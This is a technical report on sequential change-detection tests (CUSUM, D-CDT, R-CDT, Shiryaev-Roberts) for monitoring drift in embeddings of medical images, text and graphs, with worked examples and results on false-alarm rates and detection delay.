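# Detecting drift in streams of learned embeddings with sequential change-detection tests

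## What is monitored and how a detector is judged

Drift detection is the statistical monitoring of a deployed machine-learning model's inputs. A model learns from a fixed body of data, and its measured accuracy holds only while new data resemble the old. Hospitals replace scanners, patient populations shift, and people start writing about new subjects, so the accuracy measured during development eventually no longer applies. A drift detector compares recent inputs with a sample from a period in which the model was known to work, and raises an alarm when the difference exceeds what chance would produce. Jiang and Bodenham (2026), in *Adaptive online kernel changepoint detection*, trace the underlying mathematics to a 1954 paper by the statistician E. S. Page. Current detectors often run on embeddings, the vectors into which a neural network turns images, texts or graphs.

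*Empirical data drift detection experiments on real-world medical imaging data* follows a chest X-ray classifier, which predicts 14 pathologies, through 239,235 radiographs taken before and after the emergence of COVID-19 at a three-site hospital system in Mississauga, Ontario. In routine use the images arrive every day, but Dolin, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Statistically Valid Post-Deployment Monitoring Should Be Standard for AI-Based Digital Health*, describe the true diagnoses needed to check the predictions as often late, costly or unavailable. They also cite a review in which only 9 per cent of AI healthcare tools registered with the US Food and Drug Administration had a plan for surveillance after deployment. Outside medicine, Tan, Shih and Yang (2025), in *Flexible and Efficient Drift Detection without Labels*, start from the same difficulty at American Express. The US standards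 institute NIST (2026) lists both missing ground truth and the detection of drift among the barriers to monitoring deployed AI.

Ordinary software monitoring can miss a model's decline because a system can stay online and return well-formed answers while its predictions get worse. Naveed, Pasquini and colleagues (2026) call this silent failure in *Monitoring Machine Learning Systems in Production*. Monitoring that relies on labels can also fail if the labels arrive late. *Causal Parametric Drift Simulation* (2026) simulates 300 patients a day and a drift that worsens every 500 patients, or about every 1.7 days. With instant labels, an alarm on falling precision (the share of positive predictions that are correct) fired soon after the decline began. With labels delayed by a week, the alarm lagged the drift by several of these steps. With the delays of months or years that are typical of mental-health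 outcomes, it did not fire before the simulation ended.

### Why embeddings

An embedding is the vector that a trained encoder assigns to an input. *Detectable, Task-Relevant, or Harmful?* (Badea, Rotaru and colleagues, 2026) studies chest X-ray networks whose embeddings have 1,024 numbers per image. A final linear layer converts these numbers into disease scores.

Raw inputs are hard to test statistically. A greyscale image of 200 by 200 pixels has 40,000 dimensions, as the software company Seldon notes in its guide *Drift Detection*, and at that size many tests take too much computation or stop working. In medical images, pixel values also change a great deal when a patient stands two centimetres to the left, although the shift has no medical significance. The mismatch between raw values and meaning is worse for text, since two sentences can mean the same thing and share almost no words.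 Graphs, such as molecules drawn as atoms and bonds, do not even have a fixed number of coordinates. In *Concept Drift and Anomaly Detection in Graph Streams*, Zambon, Alippi and Livi (2017) solve this by measuring each graph's distance to M chosen prototype graphs. The M distances form a vector, to which any test for vectors can be applied.

Monitoring embeddings is convenient, but it can miss changes in the inputs because an encoder discards information. Song (2026), in *Nonparametric Change-Point Detection for Modern Data*, proves that if the old and new inputs produce the same distribution of embeddings, no test on the embeddings can detect the change more often than it raises false alarms. In one of Song's simulations, a test that measured 200-dimensional data along one fixed direction detected 443 of 500 shifts in the mean. Song then reversed the shift in half of the coordinates, which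 made it perpendicular to that direction without changing its size. The test then detected 34 of 500, compared with about 25 expected from false alarms alone.

### The hypotheses

Write x₁, x₂, … for the stream of embeddings. In the nominal regime, the period in which inputs follow the distribution the monitor was set up on, each embedding comes from a distribution Q₀. The operator rarely knows Q₀ and estimates what is needed from a reference sample, a set of embeddings collected in that period. The change point τ is the unknown time at which the distribution stops being Q₀. The test then decides between two hypotheses:

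H₀: x_t follows Q₀ for every t.

H₁: there is a time τ such that x_t follows Q₀ for t < τ, and a different distribution Q₁ for t ≥ τ.

Neither τ nor Q₁ is known in advance. (Some papers define τ as the last nominal observation instead of the first changed one, which shifts every delay by one.) The standard version also assumes that the embeddings are independent of one another, which embeddings of consecutive video frames clearly would not be.

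H₁ describes an abrupt change, but real drift may be gradual. Ackerman, Farchi and colleagues (2020), in *Detection of Data Drift and Outliers Affecting Machine Learning Model Performance*, simulated both on a classifier of handwritten digits trained without one of the ten digits. In one scenario, the omitted digit suddenly made up half of each batch of 20. In another, its share grew by five percentage points per batch, so no single Q₁ described the data after τ until the growth stopped. A detector built for abrupt change may still respond to gradual drift, but later.

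### Changes in the inputs and changes in what they mean

Let X be the input and Y its true label. Their joint distribution factors as P(X, Y) = P(Y | X) P(X), and either factor can change. Covariate shift is a change in P(X) while P(Y | X) stays the same, as when a hospital begins to serve an older population. Concept drift is a change in P(Y | X), as when a new medical guideline redefines who counts as ill and the same image now needs a different label. Label shift is a change in the label frequencies P(Y) while P(X | Y) stays the same. Seldon gives the example of a pneumonia outbreak. The disease looks the same in each patient, but more patients have it, so a patient with a cough is more likely to have pneumonia than before.

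A monitor on embeddings can detect only changes in the distribution of inputs, P(X). These include covariate shift, and label shift to the extent that it changes the inputs, as when more pneumonia cases lead to more X-rays showing pneumonia. No test on embeddings alone can detect pure concept drift, in which P(X) stays the same. This report therefore uses "drift" without an adjective to mean a lasting change in the distribution of inputs.

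Dolin and colleagues distinguish two tests. The first has the null hypothesis that the data distribution is the same before and after deployment. The second needs labels, and its null hypothesis is that performance has dropped by no more than a user-set tolerance. The two can disagree because embeddings can move without changing the model's answers, and performance can fall without any visible movement in the embeddings. In *Causal Parametric Drift Simulation*, for example, precision fell from 0.78 to below 0.70 while none of the label-free monitors gave a reliable signal.

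### Why a single test is not enough

The standard way to compare two batches of data is a two-sample test. Its level, commonly 5 per cent, is the probability of an alarm when both batches come from the same distribution. This level applies to a single comparison. If an operator runs an independent test at this level each day and the distribution never changes, the chance of at least one false alarm in 30 days is 1 − 0.95³⁰, or about 79 per cent. For 81 tests, Ackerman and colleagues give a figure of 98.4 per cent.

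The problem is smaller when successive tests share data, but it remains. The same researchers drew 100 normal values with an unchanged mean and tested the first 20, then the first 21, and so on up to all 100. About 23 per cent of these sequences produced at least one false alarm. Song found a similar increase when the test also searches for the date of the change. Thresholds that gave roughly 5 per cent false alarms at a single date fixed beforehand gave between 30 and 51 per cent when applied to the largest test statistic over all candidate dates.

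A stricter daily significance level only delays false alarms, because a monitored stream has no scheduled end. Testing at 0.17 per cent a day brings the chance of a false alarm within a month back down to 5 per cent, but the chance within a year is still 46 per cent.

Testing each window (a block of n consecutive embeddings) separately has a second weakness, which no choice of significance level removes. Each test ignores the data outside its own window. A long window delays the response to a severe change, while a short one is too noisy to reveal a slight change. A drift slightly too small to detect in one window can go unnoticed for weeks, even if every window shifts in the same direction. Sequential tests carry evidence from one window to the next. The best known is the CUSUM, which keeps a running sum of evidence that never drops below zero.

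### Average run length and detection delay

Let T be the time of the first alarm. The average run length, or ARL, is the expected value of T when nothing ever changes, written E∞[T]. Independent daily tests at the 5 per cent level have an ARL of 1/0.05 = 20 days. The false-alarm rate is the reciprocal of the ARL. *Sequential (Quickest) Change Detection* (2021), a survey of the field, interprets this rate as the frequency of false alarms if the operator restarts the detector after each one.

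Units matter when reading published figures. Zambon and colleagues set their tests to an ARL of 200 windows. With 25 inputs to a window, that is 5,000 inputs, or about 17 days in a clinic that sees 300 patients a day. Whether that is long enough depends on what an alarm sets off, since retraining the model every two weeks takes far more work than glancing at a dashboard.

Detection delay, E_τ[T − τ | T ≥ τ], is the expected time from the change point τ to the alarm at T, given that no false alarm came first. Raising the threshold to increase the ARL also increases the delay. Suppose a daily statistic has normally distributed noise and a drift raises it by two standard deviations. A one-sided threshold at the 5 per cent level gives an ARL of 20 days and detects the drift in 1.6 days on average, counting the day of the alarm. A threshold that gives an ARL of 1,000 days increases that average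 to a little over seven days.

Delay also depends on when the change happens, because a detector with memory may be in a better or worse state to catch it at that moment. *Beyond boundaries* (2024), a review of the statistician Gary Lorden's work, explains that no procedure has the smallest delay for every change point at a given ARL. Lorden therefore judged a detector by its worst-case delay over all change points and all possible histories before them. The 2021 survey calls this criterion pessimistic and also describes a milder one, due to Moshe Pollak, which takes the worst change point but averages over the history before it.

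### A long run length is not a promise of silence

An ARL of 1,000 days is an average, so the first false alarm can come much earlier or later. If a detector has a 1-in-1,000 chance of a false alarm each day, independently, its ARL is 1,000 days, but it has a 31 per cent chance of a false alarm within the first year and is certain to raise one eventually. A detector that raises a false alarm on day 1 with probability one half, and otherwise on day 1,999, also has an ARL of exactly 1,000 days.

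Ramdas (2026), in *A complete characterization of sequential testability and change detectability in i.i.d. models*, objects that the ARL constrains only a mean and so permits false alarms bunched at the start. He adds the requirement that the probability of a false alarm by time n be at most n/γ for every n, where γ is the target ARL. For γ = 1,000, the probability of a false alarm in the first 30 days can be at most 3 per cent, which rules out the strange detector. The extra condition cannot replace the ARL, because an alarm equally likely on each of the days 1 to 1,000 satisfies it but has a mean of only 500.5 days. Cobb, Van Looveren and Klaise (2021), in *Sequential Multivariate Change Detection with Calibrated and Memoryless False Detection Rates*, address the same problem with thresholds that vary over time to keep the false-alarm rate constant from step to step.

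A much stronger requirement is that the probability of ever raising a false alarm, P∞(T < ∞), stay below some α. Tests that meet it are called anytime-valid, and they have an infinite ARL because, with probability at least 1 − α, they never raise a false alarm. A long ARL, or even an infinite one, does not guarantee anytime validity, and Song lists assuming that it does among the common pitfalls of online monitoring.

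The stronger guarantee slows detection. Saha and Ramdas (2026), in *Non-partitioned e-detectors for nonparametric sequential change detection*, find that the added delay grows at most logarithmically with the time at which the change occurs. In their setting the nominal distribution is unknown, so a stream that follows Q₁ from its first observation counts as having no change, and the test must raise no alarm on it with probability at least 1 − α. Under mild conditions, the test then has some chance of never raising an alarm even when Q₁ arrives later as a real change, which makes the expected delay infinite. They instead give a bound on the delay that holds with high probability. This particular argument does not apply to a monitor whose nominal distribution is fixed in advance. For most operators, the choice depends on whether they can tolerate an occasional false alarm; if they can, the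 ARL is the more natural measure.

### Four tools from statistics

Setting a threshold requires knowing how far a window of embeddings strays from the reference by chance alone. Detectors often work with averages because the distribution of a single embedding is usually irregular. By the central limit theorem, the average of n independent draws from a distribution with finite variance is approximately normal when n is large, even if the individual draws are not. Its standard deviation is that of one draw divided by √n. For example, a coordinate that equals 0 for 90 per cent of inputs and 10 for the rest has mean 1 and standard deviation 3, and its distribution is far from normal. The average over 900 independent inputs is close to normal with standard deviation 3/√900 = 0.1, so it falls between 0.8 and 1.2 about 95 per cent of the time.

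An embedding's many coordinates tend to vary together. Covariance measures this for a pair of coordinates by averaging the product of their deviations from their means. If two coordinates each have variance 1 and their covariance is 0.9, an input that is high on one is nearly always high on the other. The covariance matrix Σ contains the covariance of every pair, with the variances on the diagonal.

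The deviations (2, 2) and (2, −2) from the mean both have an ordinary length of 2.83, but only the first fits the pattern of the data. The Mahalanobis distance, √(dᵀΣ⁻¹d) for a deviation d, measures length in units of the data's spread, so it is 2.05 for (2, 2) and 8.94 for (2, −2).

Whether a distance of 2.05 is large depends on the number of coordinates, M. If the mean and Σ are the true ones, the squared Mahalanobis distance of a normal vector exactly follows the chi-squared distribution with M degrees of freedom, which is the distribution of a sum of M squared independent standard normal variables. For M = 2, the squared distance exceeds 5.99 by chance in 5 per cent of cases. The deviation (2, 2), with a squared distance of 4.2, is therefore unremarkable, while (2, −2), with 80, would practically never occur by chance. For M = 64, the average squared distance is already 64, and the 5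 per cent threshold is near 84. Zambon and colleagues apply this distribution to the gap between a window's mean and the reference mean, so they can set the threshold from M and the tolerated rate of false alarms, without any example of drift.

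## The test built on the central limit theorem, step by step

Zambon and colleagues designed the test for streams of graphs, but it works for embeddings of any kind. It reduces each window to one distance, accumulates the distances in a CUSUM, and raises an alarm when the sum crosses a threshold found by simulation.

### The reference sample

The operator first collects N embeddings in the nominal regime (the paper writes |T| for N) and computes their mean x̄₀ and covariance matrix V:

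x̄₀ = (1/N) Σ xᵢ

V = (1/(N − 1)) Σ (xᵢ − x̄₀)(xᵢ − x̄₀)ᵀ

The matrix V has M(M + 1)/2 distinct entries, which is 10 for M = 4, 2,080 for M = 64, and 524,800 for chest X-ray embeddings with 1,024 numbers. If N is not larger than M, V has no inverse and the Mahalanobis distance does not exist. *A Review of Artificial Intelligence Impacting Statistical Process Monitoring and Future Directions* (2025) gives the number of unknown covariances as the reason tests of this kind are hard to set up in high dimensions. Zambon and colleagues mostly used four or eight coordinates.

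For graphs, the operator must also choose the M prototypes whose distances to a new graph form its embedding. The distance is an edit distance, the total penalty for the changes that turn one graph into another. Zambon and colleagues start with M random graphs from the reference sample and assign every graph to its nearest prototype. They then replace each group's prototype with the member whose greatest distance to any other member is smallest, and repeat both steps until the prototypes stop changing. They choose the prototypes and set up the test on separate parts of the sample, 1,300 graphs in all.

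By the triangle inequality, the distances from two graphs to the same prototype differ by no more than the distance between the two graphs. A large gap between embeddings therefore means that the graphs differ, although two different graphs can share an embedding.

### From a window to a distance

In operation, the test cuts the stream into non-overlapping windows of n embeddings and computes the mean x̄_w of each window w. If the embeddings are independent and nothing has changed, x̄_w is approximately normal with covariance V/n. The reference mean x̄₀ is also an average, with covariance V/N. The two means come from different data, so their covariances add, and the difference x̄_w − x̄₀ has mean zero and covariance

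Σ = (1/N + 1/n) V.

The test measures this difference by its Mahalanobis distance s_w:

s_w² = (x̄_w − x̄₀)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (x̄_w − x̄₀).

Multiplying the difference by Σ^(−1/2), a step known as whitening, turns it into M uncorrelated coordinates with variance 1. Because the difference is approximately normal, these coordinates are approximately independent standard normal variables. Their squares add up to s_w², so s_w² approximately follows a chi-squared distribution with M degrees of freedom.

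The term 1/N accounts for the error in the reference mean. With N = 1,000 and n = 25 it has little effect, raising the factor in front of V from 0.040 to 0.041. With a small reference sample, estimation error can be serious. Allévius and Höhle (2017), in *Prospective Detection of Outbreaks*, describe a rule from the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention that compares a day's case count with the previous seven days and raises an alarm at three standard deviations above their mean. For normally distributed data, the false-alarm probability is 1.55 per cent a day, compared with 0.13 per cent if the mean and standard deviation were known exactly, because seven days are too few to determine them. The chi-squared step above likewise treats the estimated V as exact. It also does not account for the error in x̄₀ being the same in every window, which means successive distances are not fully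 independent.

Fixed windows have the advantage that the normal approximation is equally good in each. Some other tests try every split of the data into "before" and "after", including splits with a very short segment. Ross (2013), in *Sequential Change Detection in the Presence of Unknown Parameters*, examined such a test, whose statistic should average 2 for each split. When one segment contained two observations, the average was 2.30, however long the stream was. The excess raised the thresholds and slowed detection.

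### The running sum

The test accumulates the distances with the CUSUM recursion:

S₀ = 0, S_w = max(0, S_{w−1} + s_w − q).

Each window adds its distance and subtracts the slack q. In the nominal regime the sum should tend downward, so q must exceed the average nominal distance. Zambon and colleagues choose q so that q² is the 0.75 quantile of the chi-squared distribution, the value that s_w² stays below in 75 per cent of nominal windows. For M = 3 this quantile is 4.11, so q is 2.03, while the nominal distance averages 1.60. (Their experimental section gives the slack as the quantile itself. For unsquared distances, this has to mean its square root.)

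In *Change Detection in Graph Streams by Learning Graph Embeddings on Constant-Curvature Manifolds*, Grattarola, Zambon and colleagues (2018) accumulate s_w² instead of s_w, which gives a single extreme window more weight. For M = 3, the nominal average is then 3 and the slack is 4.11. The examples below use the squared version because its averages are easy to calculate.

The following invented sequence shows the recursion at work for M = 3, with a drift that begins in window 4.

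| Window | Squared distance | Minus slack of 4.11 | Running sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.0 | −2.11 | 0 |
| 2 | 5.1 | 0.99 | 0.99 |
| 3 | 1.2 | −2.91 | 0 |
| 4 | 9.0 | 4.89 | 4.89 |
| 5 | 7.5 | 3.39 | 8.28 |
| 6 | 11.2 | 7.09 | 15.37 |

One nominal window in 200 has a squared distance above 12.84. None of the six windows reaches that value, so a test applied to each window separately at this level would raise no alarm. But the running sum grows quickly from window 4 onward.

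The reset to zero keeps a long quiet period from delaying detection. Without the reset, the sum would fall by 1.11 per nominal window on average and reach about −1,110 after 1,000 windows. A drift that raised the sum by 5 per window would then take more than 220 windows just to bring it back to zero.

Page's original CUSUM adds up log-likelihood ratios, which measure how much better the changed distribution Q₁ explains an observation than the nominal distribution Q₀ does. Computing them requires knowing Q₁. This test instead uses the distance minus the slack, which, like the log-likelihood ratio, is negative on average before the change and, if the change is large enough, positive on average afterwards.

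The drawback of using a distance is that it discards the direction of a deviation. Two windows that deviate in opposite directions raise the sum as much as two that deviate in the same direction, although only the second pair suggests a lasting shift of the mean. Allévius and Höhle make a related objection for disease counts, where only an increase indicates an outbreak but a decrease of the same size produces the same distance.

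### Thresholds for a constant false-alarm rate

The sum starts at zero and needs some time to reach its usual range, so a fixed threshold would produce fewer false alarms at the start than later. Zambon and colleagues therefore give each window its own threshold h_w, chosen so that in the nominal regime

P(S_w > h_w | S_i ≤ h_i for all i < w) = α.

In words, if no alarm has occurred so far, the next window raises one with probability α. The chance of getting through w windows without an alarm is then (1 − α)^w. The mean of a waiting time is the sum of the probabilities that it exceeds 0, 1, 2 and so on. With T counted in windows, this gives

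E∞[T] = 1 + (1 − α) + (1 − α)² + … = 1/α.

An α of 1/200 therefore gives an average run length of 200 windows. This matches the geometric waiting time that Song derives for independent tests, even though successive values of S_w are strongly dependent.

This result requires the condition "no earlier alarm". Suppose the operator instead chose each h_w so that S_w exceeded it with probability α, without conditioning on there being no earlier alarm. The exceedances would still make up a fraction α of all windows, but they would cluster, with long gaps between clusters, because S_w retains most of S_{w−1}. The average time to the first alarm would then typically be longer than 1/α windows, by an amount that α alone does not determine.

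No formula gives these thresholds, so they have to come from simulation. Ross, Tasoulis and Adams (2012), in *Sequential Monitoring of a Bernoulli Sequence when the Pre-change Parameter is Unknown*, describe the procedure for a stream of successes and failures. For the squared version of the present test it works as follows:

1. Simulate a million streams of independent chi-squared values with M degrees of freedom, and compute S₁ in each.
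2. Set h₁ so that a fraction α of the streams exceed it.
3. Discard those streams, since they have already raised an alarm.
4. Compute S₂ in the remaining streams, set h₂ so that a fraction α of them exceed it, and continue in this way.

The unsquared version takes the square root of each simulated value first. The first threshold needs no simulation. With M = 3 and α = 1/200, it is 12.84 − 4.11 = 8.73.

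Fewer streams survive as the procedure goes on. At α = 1/200, about 6,650 of a million remain after 1,000 windows, and only about 33 of those exceed the next threshold, so the estimate of that threshold is noisy. Ross smooths the sequence of thresholds to reduce such noise. Ross and colleagues found that their thresholds slowly levelled off, and they use the 2,000th value for every later step.

The simulation depends only on M, q and α, so the same table of thresholds for M = 3 works for both X-rays and molecules, as long as the windows are long enough for the normal approximation to hold.

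The same principle works for monitoring that ends on a fixed date. *Nonparametric sequential change-point detection for multivariate time series* (2020) spreads a total false-alarm probability evenly over the monitoring period and relates this approach to earlier work in industrial process control.

After an alarm, the sum returns to zero and monitoring can start again. Zambon and colleagues use the time of the alarm as their estimate of the change point, so the estimate is late by the whole detection delay. The last window before the alarm in which the sum was zero gives an earlier estimate, because all the accumulated evidence comes from later windows.

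### A worked example

In this example, the embeddings have M = 3 whitened coordinates, so V is the identity matrix. The reference sample has N = 1,000 embeddings and each window has n = 25. At the change point, the mean of one coordinate moves by 0.5 standard deviations. If that coordinate is normally distributed, its old and new distributions overlap by 80 per cent, so a single embedding is weak evidence of the change.

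Averaging makes the shift visible. Each coordinate of x̄_w − x̄₀ has variance 1/1,000 + 1/25 = 0.041. A shift of size δ adds δ²/0.041 to the expected squared distance:

- before the change: E[s_w²] = 3
- after the change: E[s_w²] = 3 + 0.5²/0.041 = 9.1

With a slack of 4.11, the increment averages −1.11 per window before the change and +4.99 after it. The unsquared version uses a slack of 2.03, and its average distance rises from 1.60 before the change to 2.87 after it.

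The slack also determines which shifts are too small to make the sum build up. The expected squared distance exceeds 4.11 only if δ is greater than 0.21 standard deviations. For smaller shifts, the sum still tends downward after the change, and an alarm comes only somewhat sooner than a false alarm would have. Windows of 100 embeddings lower this limit to 0.11, but the operator waits four times as long for each new value of the sum.

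A lower slack would let the test detect smaller shifts, but Grattarola and colleagues advise against reducing it to the nominal average, because any small error in estimating that average would then eventually cause a false alarm. They also cite a rule from quality control that sets the slack at the nominal average plus half the increase the designer expects. For the shift in this example, with a nominal average of 3, the slack would be 6.05.

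### The older tests behind it

The distance comes from Harold Hotelling's T² chart of 1947, which computes the squared Mahalanobis distance of each new observation and compares it with a fixed limit. Allévius and Höhle explain that this chart is ineffective against small and moderate changes because it does not accumulate evidence over time. In 1988 Crosier combined it with Page's CUSUM by accumulating the square root of T² with the recursion S_t = max(0, S_{t−1} + T_t − k). Zambon and colleagues apply the same recursion to window means, so they can rely on the central limit theorem instead of assuming that individual observations are normal. *A Review of Artificial Intelligence Impacting Statistical Process Monitoring and Future Directions* lists related multivariate charts based on exponentially weighted moving averages, which give observations less weight as they age. For changes in spread,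 *A Review of Dispersion Control Charts for Multivariate Individual Observations* (2019) describes separate CUSUM charts, the earliest by Healy in 1987, all designed for normally distributed data.

### Learned embeddings on curved spaces

Grattarola and colleagues replace the prototypes with a neural network and allow the embeddings to lie in a curved space. Distances between graphs often do not fit into flat space without distortion. They consider spaces of constant curvature κ, which are flat when κ = 0, spherical when κ > 0, and hyperbolic when κ < 0. In a hyperbolic space, the area around a point grows much faster with distance than on a plane.

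The network is an adversarial autoencoder. Its encoder turns a graph into a short vector, and its decoder is trained to rebuild the graph from that vector, which encourages embeddings that retain the graph's structure. A second network, the discriminator, learns to distinguish the encoder's outputs from random points on the chosen surface. Training the encoder to produce outputs that the discriminator can't distinguish from those points moves the embeddings towards the surface. A simpler variant replaces the discriminator with a fixed formula that scores how close a vector lies to the surface. Since neither method puts every embedding exactly on the surface, a final step projects them onto it. Monitoring needs only the encoder and this projection.

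On a curved space, distance means geodesic distance, the length of the shortest path within the space. On a sphere of radius 1, it is the angle between two points in radians, arccos(x · y). Two points 90 degrees apart have a geodesic distance of 1.57, while the straight line between them through the interior has length 1.41.

The ordinary mean also needs a replacement, since the average of points on a sphere lies inside the sphere. The Fréchet mean μ₀ is the point on the surface with the smallest average squared geodesic distance to the data. In flat space it equals the ordinary mean. On a sphere it may not be unique. Bhattacharya and Lin (2018), in *Differential Geometry for Model Independent Analysis of Images and Other Non-Euclidean Data*, give the example of points spread evenly along the equator, where both poles are Fréchet means. They also state conditions that guarantee uniqueness.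 On an ordinary sphere, the mean is unique if all the data lie within an open hemisphere. In hyperbolic space, it is unique whenever the average squared distance is finite.

### D-CDT and R-CDT

D-CDT, the distance-based test, replaces each embedding zᵢ with a single number, its geodesic distance from the reference mean:

uᵢ = ρ(μ₀, zᵢ).

The windowed CUSUM then monitors the average of these distances, with M = 1. *Anomaly and Change Detection in Graph Streams through Constant-Curvature Manifold Embeddings* (Zambon, Livi and Alippi, 2018) describes an earlier test that also monitors geodesic distances. That test adds each distance directly to its running sum, without windows, so the sum tends to rise only when distances grow. D-CDT squares the difference between a window's average distance and its nominal value, so it also detects embeddings that move closer to the reference mean.

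R-CDT, the Riemannian test, keeps the direction of each embedding as well. It uses the log map, which flattens the space around μ₀ onto the plane that touches it there:

uᵢ = Log_μ₀(zᵢ).

The resulting vector's length is the geodesic distance from μ₀ to zᵢ, and it points in the direction in which the shortest path to zᵢ leaves μ₀. A world map centred on the North Pole can work the same way, showing every city at its true distance and direction from the pole. On a sphere, the log map is defined everywhere except at the point opposite μ₀, because shortest paths to that point leave μ₀ in every direction.

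In the nominal regime these vectors average to zero because μ₀ is their reference mean. R-CDT tests whether a window's average departs from zero, using Bhattacharya and Lin's version of the central limit theorem for curved spaces. In flat space the log map only subtracts μ₀, and R-CDT becomes the test of Zambon and colleagues with squared distances.

Grattarola and colleagues omit the term 1/N from the covariance. Since they make each window 0.1 per cent as long as the training sample, including the term would change the covariance by only 0.1 per cent. With a training sample of 5,000 graphs, each window contains only five, so the normal approximation has to hold for averages of five graphs.

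### Several spaces at once

An operator rarely knows which curvature suits the data. Grattarola and colleagues therefore train one network to produce three embeddings of each graph, in spaces of curvature −1, 0 and 1. D-CDT measures each embedding's distance from the reference mean in its space, and a single test with M = 3 monitors the vector of three distances.

R-CDT runs a separate CUSUM test in each of the three spaces and raises an alarm if any of them does. Running all three at level α would raise too many false alarms, so R-CDT applies a Bonferroni correction and runs each at α/3. The probability that at least one test exceeds its threshold in a given window is at most the sum of the three individual probabilities, whether or not the tests are independent.

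With the paper's setting of α = 0.01, each test has an average run length of 300 windows. The combination's average run length would be about 100 windows if the tests were independent, and 300 if all three always raised their alarms together. In the second case, the correction would have made the combination three times stricter than necessary. Despite this possible loss of sensitivity, R-CDT on the three spaces was the best configuration in most of the paper's experiments.

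### Which changes each test can detect

The two tests summarise different aspects of the embeddings, so one can easily detect a change that the other cannot detect at all. The table gives the expected squared distance per window for the worked example's set-up, in flat space. The first four rows assume normally distributed coordinates. In the last row, the nominal embeddings form two equally large groups, one with a first coordinate of +1 and the other with −1, and only the +1 group remains after the change.

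| Change | R-CDT (slack 4.11) | D-CDT (slack 1.32) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 3.0 | 1.0 |
| Mean of one coordinate moves by 0.5 | 9.1 | 1.3 |
| Variance of every coordinate doubles | 5.9 | 25.5 |
| Variance of every coordinate halves | 1.5 | 12.3 |
| One of two opposite groups disappears | 26.4 | 1.0 |

D-CDT barely responds to the shift of 0.5. The shift moves some embeddings away from the reference mean and others towards it, so the average distance rises by only a tenth of its standard deviation, and the expected value does not clearly exceed the slack. In the last row, D-CDT does not respond at all. Such a change could occur in a clinic with two scanners whose images have embeddings on opposite sides of the reference mean. If one scanner breaks down, the mean of the embeddings moves far, but the remaining embeddings are as far from the reference mean as before.

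R-CDT detects both of these changes. Its weakness, as Bhattacharya and Lin point out, is that many different distributions have the same mean, and a comparison of means is not designed to tell them apart. The table shows that R-CDT can still detect some symmetric changes in spread. When the variance doubles, window means scatter more widely around the unchanged centre, and the CUSUM adds up their distances regardless of direction. The expected value of 5.9 exceeds the slack, so the sum tends to rise.

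This sensitivity to spread is limited. The variance of every coordinate has to grow by more than 38 per cent before the expected value passes 4.11, and doubling the variance of a single coordinate raises it only to 3.98. Longer windows do not help. With 100 embeddings per window, the expected value for the shift of 0.5 rises from 9.1 to 25.7, but for a doubled variance it is still only 5.7. A decrease in spread lowers the statistic and keeps the sum near zero, so R-CDT misses it entirely. For example, R-CDT would miss a faulty camera that starts to send nearly identical images resembling the average one. D-CDT would detect this quickly. An operator who wants to cover both kinds of change can run both tests, but must then divide the tolerated false-alarm rate between them.

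## What theory guarantees about false alarms and delay

D-CDT and R-CDT need no description of the drift they are meant to catch. To judge how much detection speed they give up as a result, we can compare them with the fastest possible test for a drift the operator knows exactly. Statisticians have largely worked out how fast that test can be for independent observations. For a running sum of distances, theory gives only a guaranteed average run length and an approximate delay. Both are simple enough to calculate by hand and use when choosing the window, the slack and the threshold.

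### The fastest detection of a known change

Let f₀ and f₁ be the densities of the nominal distribution Q₀ and the changed distribution Q₁. For an observation x, the log-likelihood ratio is log(f₁(x)/f₀(x)). Its average after the change is the Kullback-Leibler divergence,

D = E₁[log(f₁(x)/f₀(x))],

which is zero only if the two distributions are the same. With natural logarithms, its unit is the nat. If one whitened, normally distributed coordinate moves by δ standard deviations, the log-likelihood ratio is δ(x − δ/2) and D is δ²/2. The shift of 0.5 in the worked example therefore yields 0.125 nats per observation.

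Page's CUSUM of 1954 adds up these log-likelihood ratios. The textbook chapter *Change Detection Algorithms* explains it as a repeated sequential test. Each test runs until the sum either reaches a threshold h, which raises the alarm, or falls to zero, which starts a new test. The observations since the last restart act as a window whose length adjusts to the data, so the operator doesn't have to choose a window size.

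Lorden (1971), in *Procedures for Reacting to a Change in Distribution*, showed that this procedure is close to the best possible. For a long average run length γ, the worst-case delay of any test is at least about

log(γ) / D,

and Page's CUSUM attains this value to first order, meaning that the ratio of its delay to the optimum tends to 1 as γ grows. Itkin (2026), in *Quickest Detection of Hallucination Onset*, gives the intuition. Each observation after the change supplies D nats of evidence on average, and a test that may raise only one false alarm per γ observations must collect about log(γ) nats before it stops. For one false alarm per 5,000 observations, log(γ) is 8.52, so a shift of 0.5 takes about 68 observations to detect. A shift of half that size takes four times as long. A tenfold increase in γ is much cheaper, adding only 18 observations.

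*Optimal Stopping Times for Detecting Changes in Distributions* (Moustakides, 1986) removed the need for γ to be large. It showed that, at any average run length, no test has a smaller worst-case delay than Page's CUSUM with its threshold set to give exactly that run length. For a known shift of 0.5 and a run length of 5,000, a standard approximation for normal data puts this delay at about 44 observations. The 68 given by Lorden's first-order formula is therefore a rough estimate, not a lower bound, because the formula leaves out constants that still matter at this run length.

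*Sequential change detection revisited* (2008) derives Lorden's worst-case criterion from the assumption that the time of the change may depend, in some unknown way, on the data observed so far. An attacker who can see the monitor and waits until its sum is at zero would create such a dependence. The timing of most drift in a clinic, such as drift caused by replacing a scanner, would not depend on recent embeddings. If the time of the change does not depend on the data, the same derivation leads to Pollak's milder criterion.

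### The Shiryaev-Roberts rule

Under Pollak's criterion, the best-studied rules use the Shiryaev-Roberts statistic:

R₀ = 0, R_t = (1 + R_{t−1}) · f₁(x_t)/f₀(x_t).

The test raises an alarm when R_t reaches a threshold A. CUSUM uses only the likelihood ratio for the most plausible change point, whereas R_t sums the ratios for all possible change points. Polunchenko and Tartakovsky (2011), in *State-of-the-Art in Sequential Change-Point Detection*, derive R_t from a Bayesian rule in which the change has a fixed probability p of occurring at each step. The rule's statistic becomes R_t as p tends to zero.

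In *Optimal Detection of a Change in Distribution* (1985), Pollak proposed starting R at a random value instead of zero. The value is drawn from the distribution R settles into after a long time without an alarm. The expected delay is then the same for every change point, and the gap between it and the smallest possible delay shrinks to zero as the run length grows. If R starts at zero, the gap stays bounded but does not vanish. It can be considerable for slight drifts because it depends on a constant divided by D. At D = 0.125, each nat in that constant adds eight observations to the delay.

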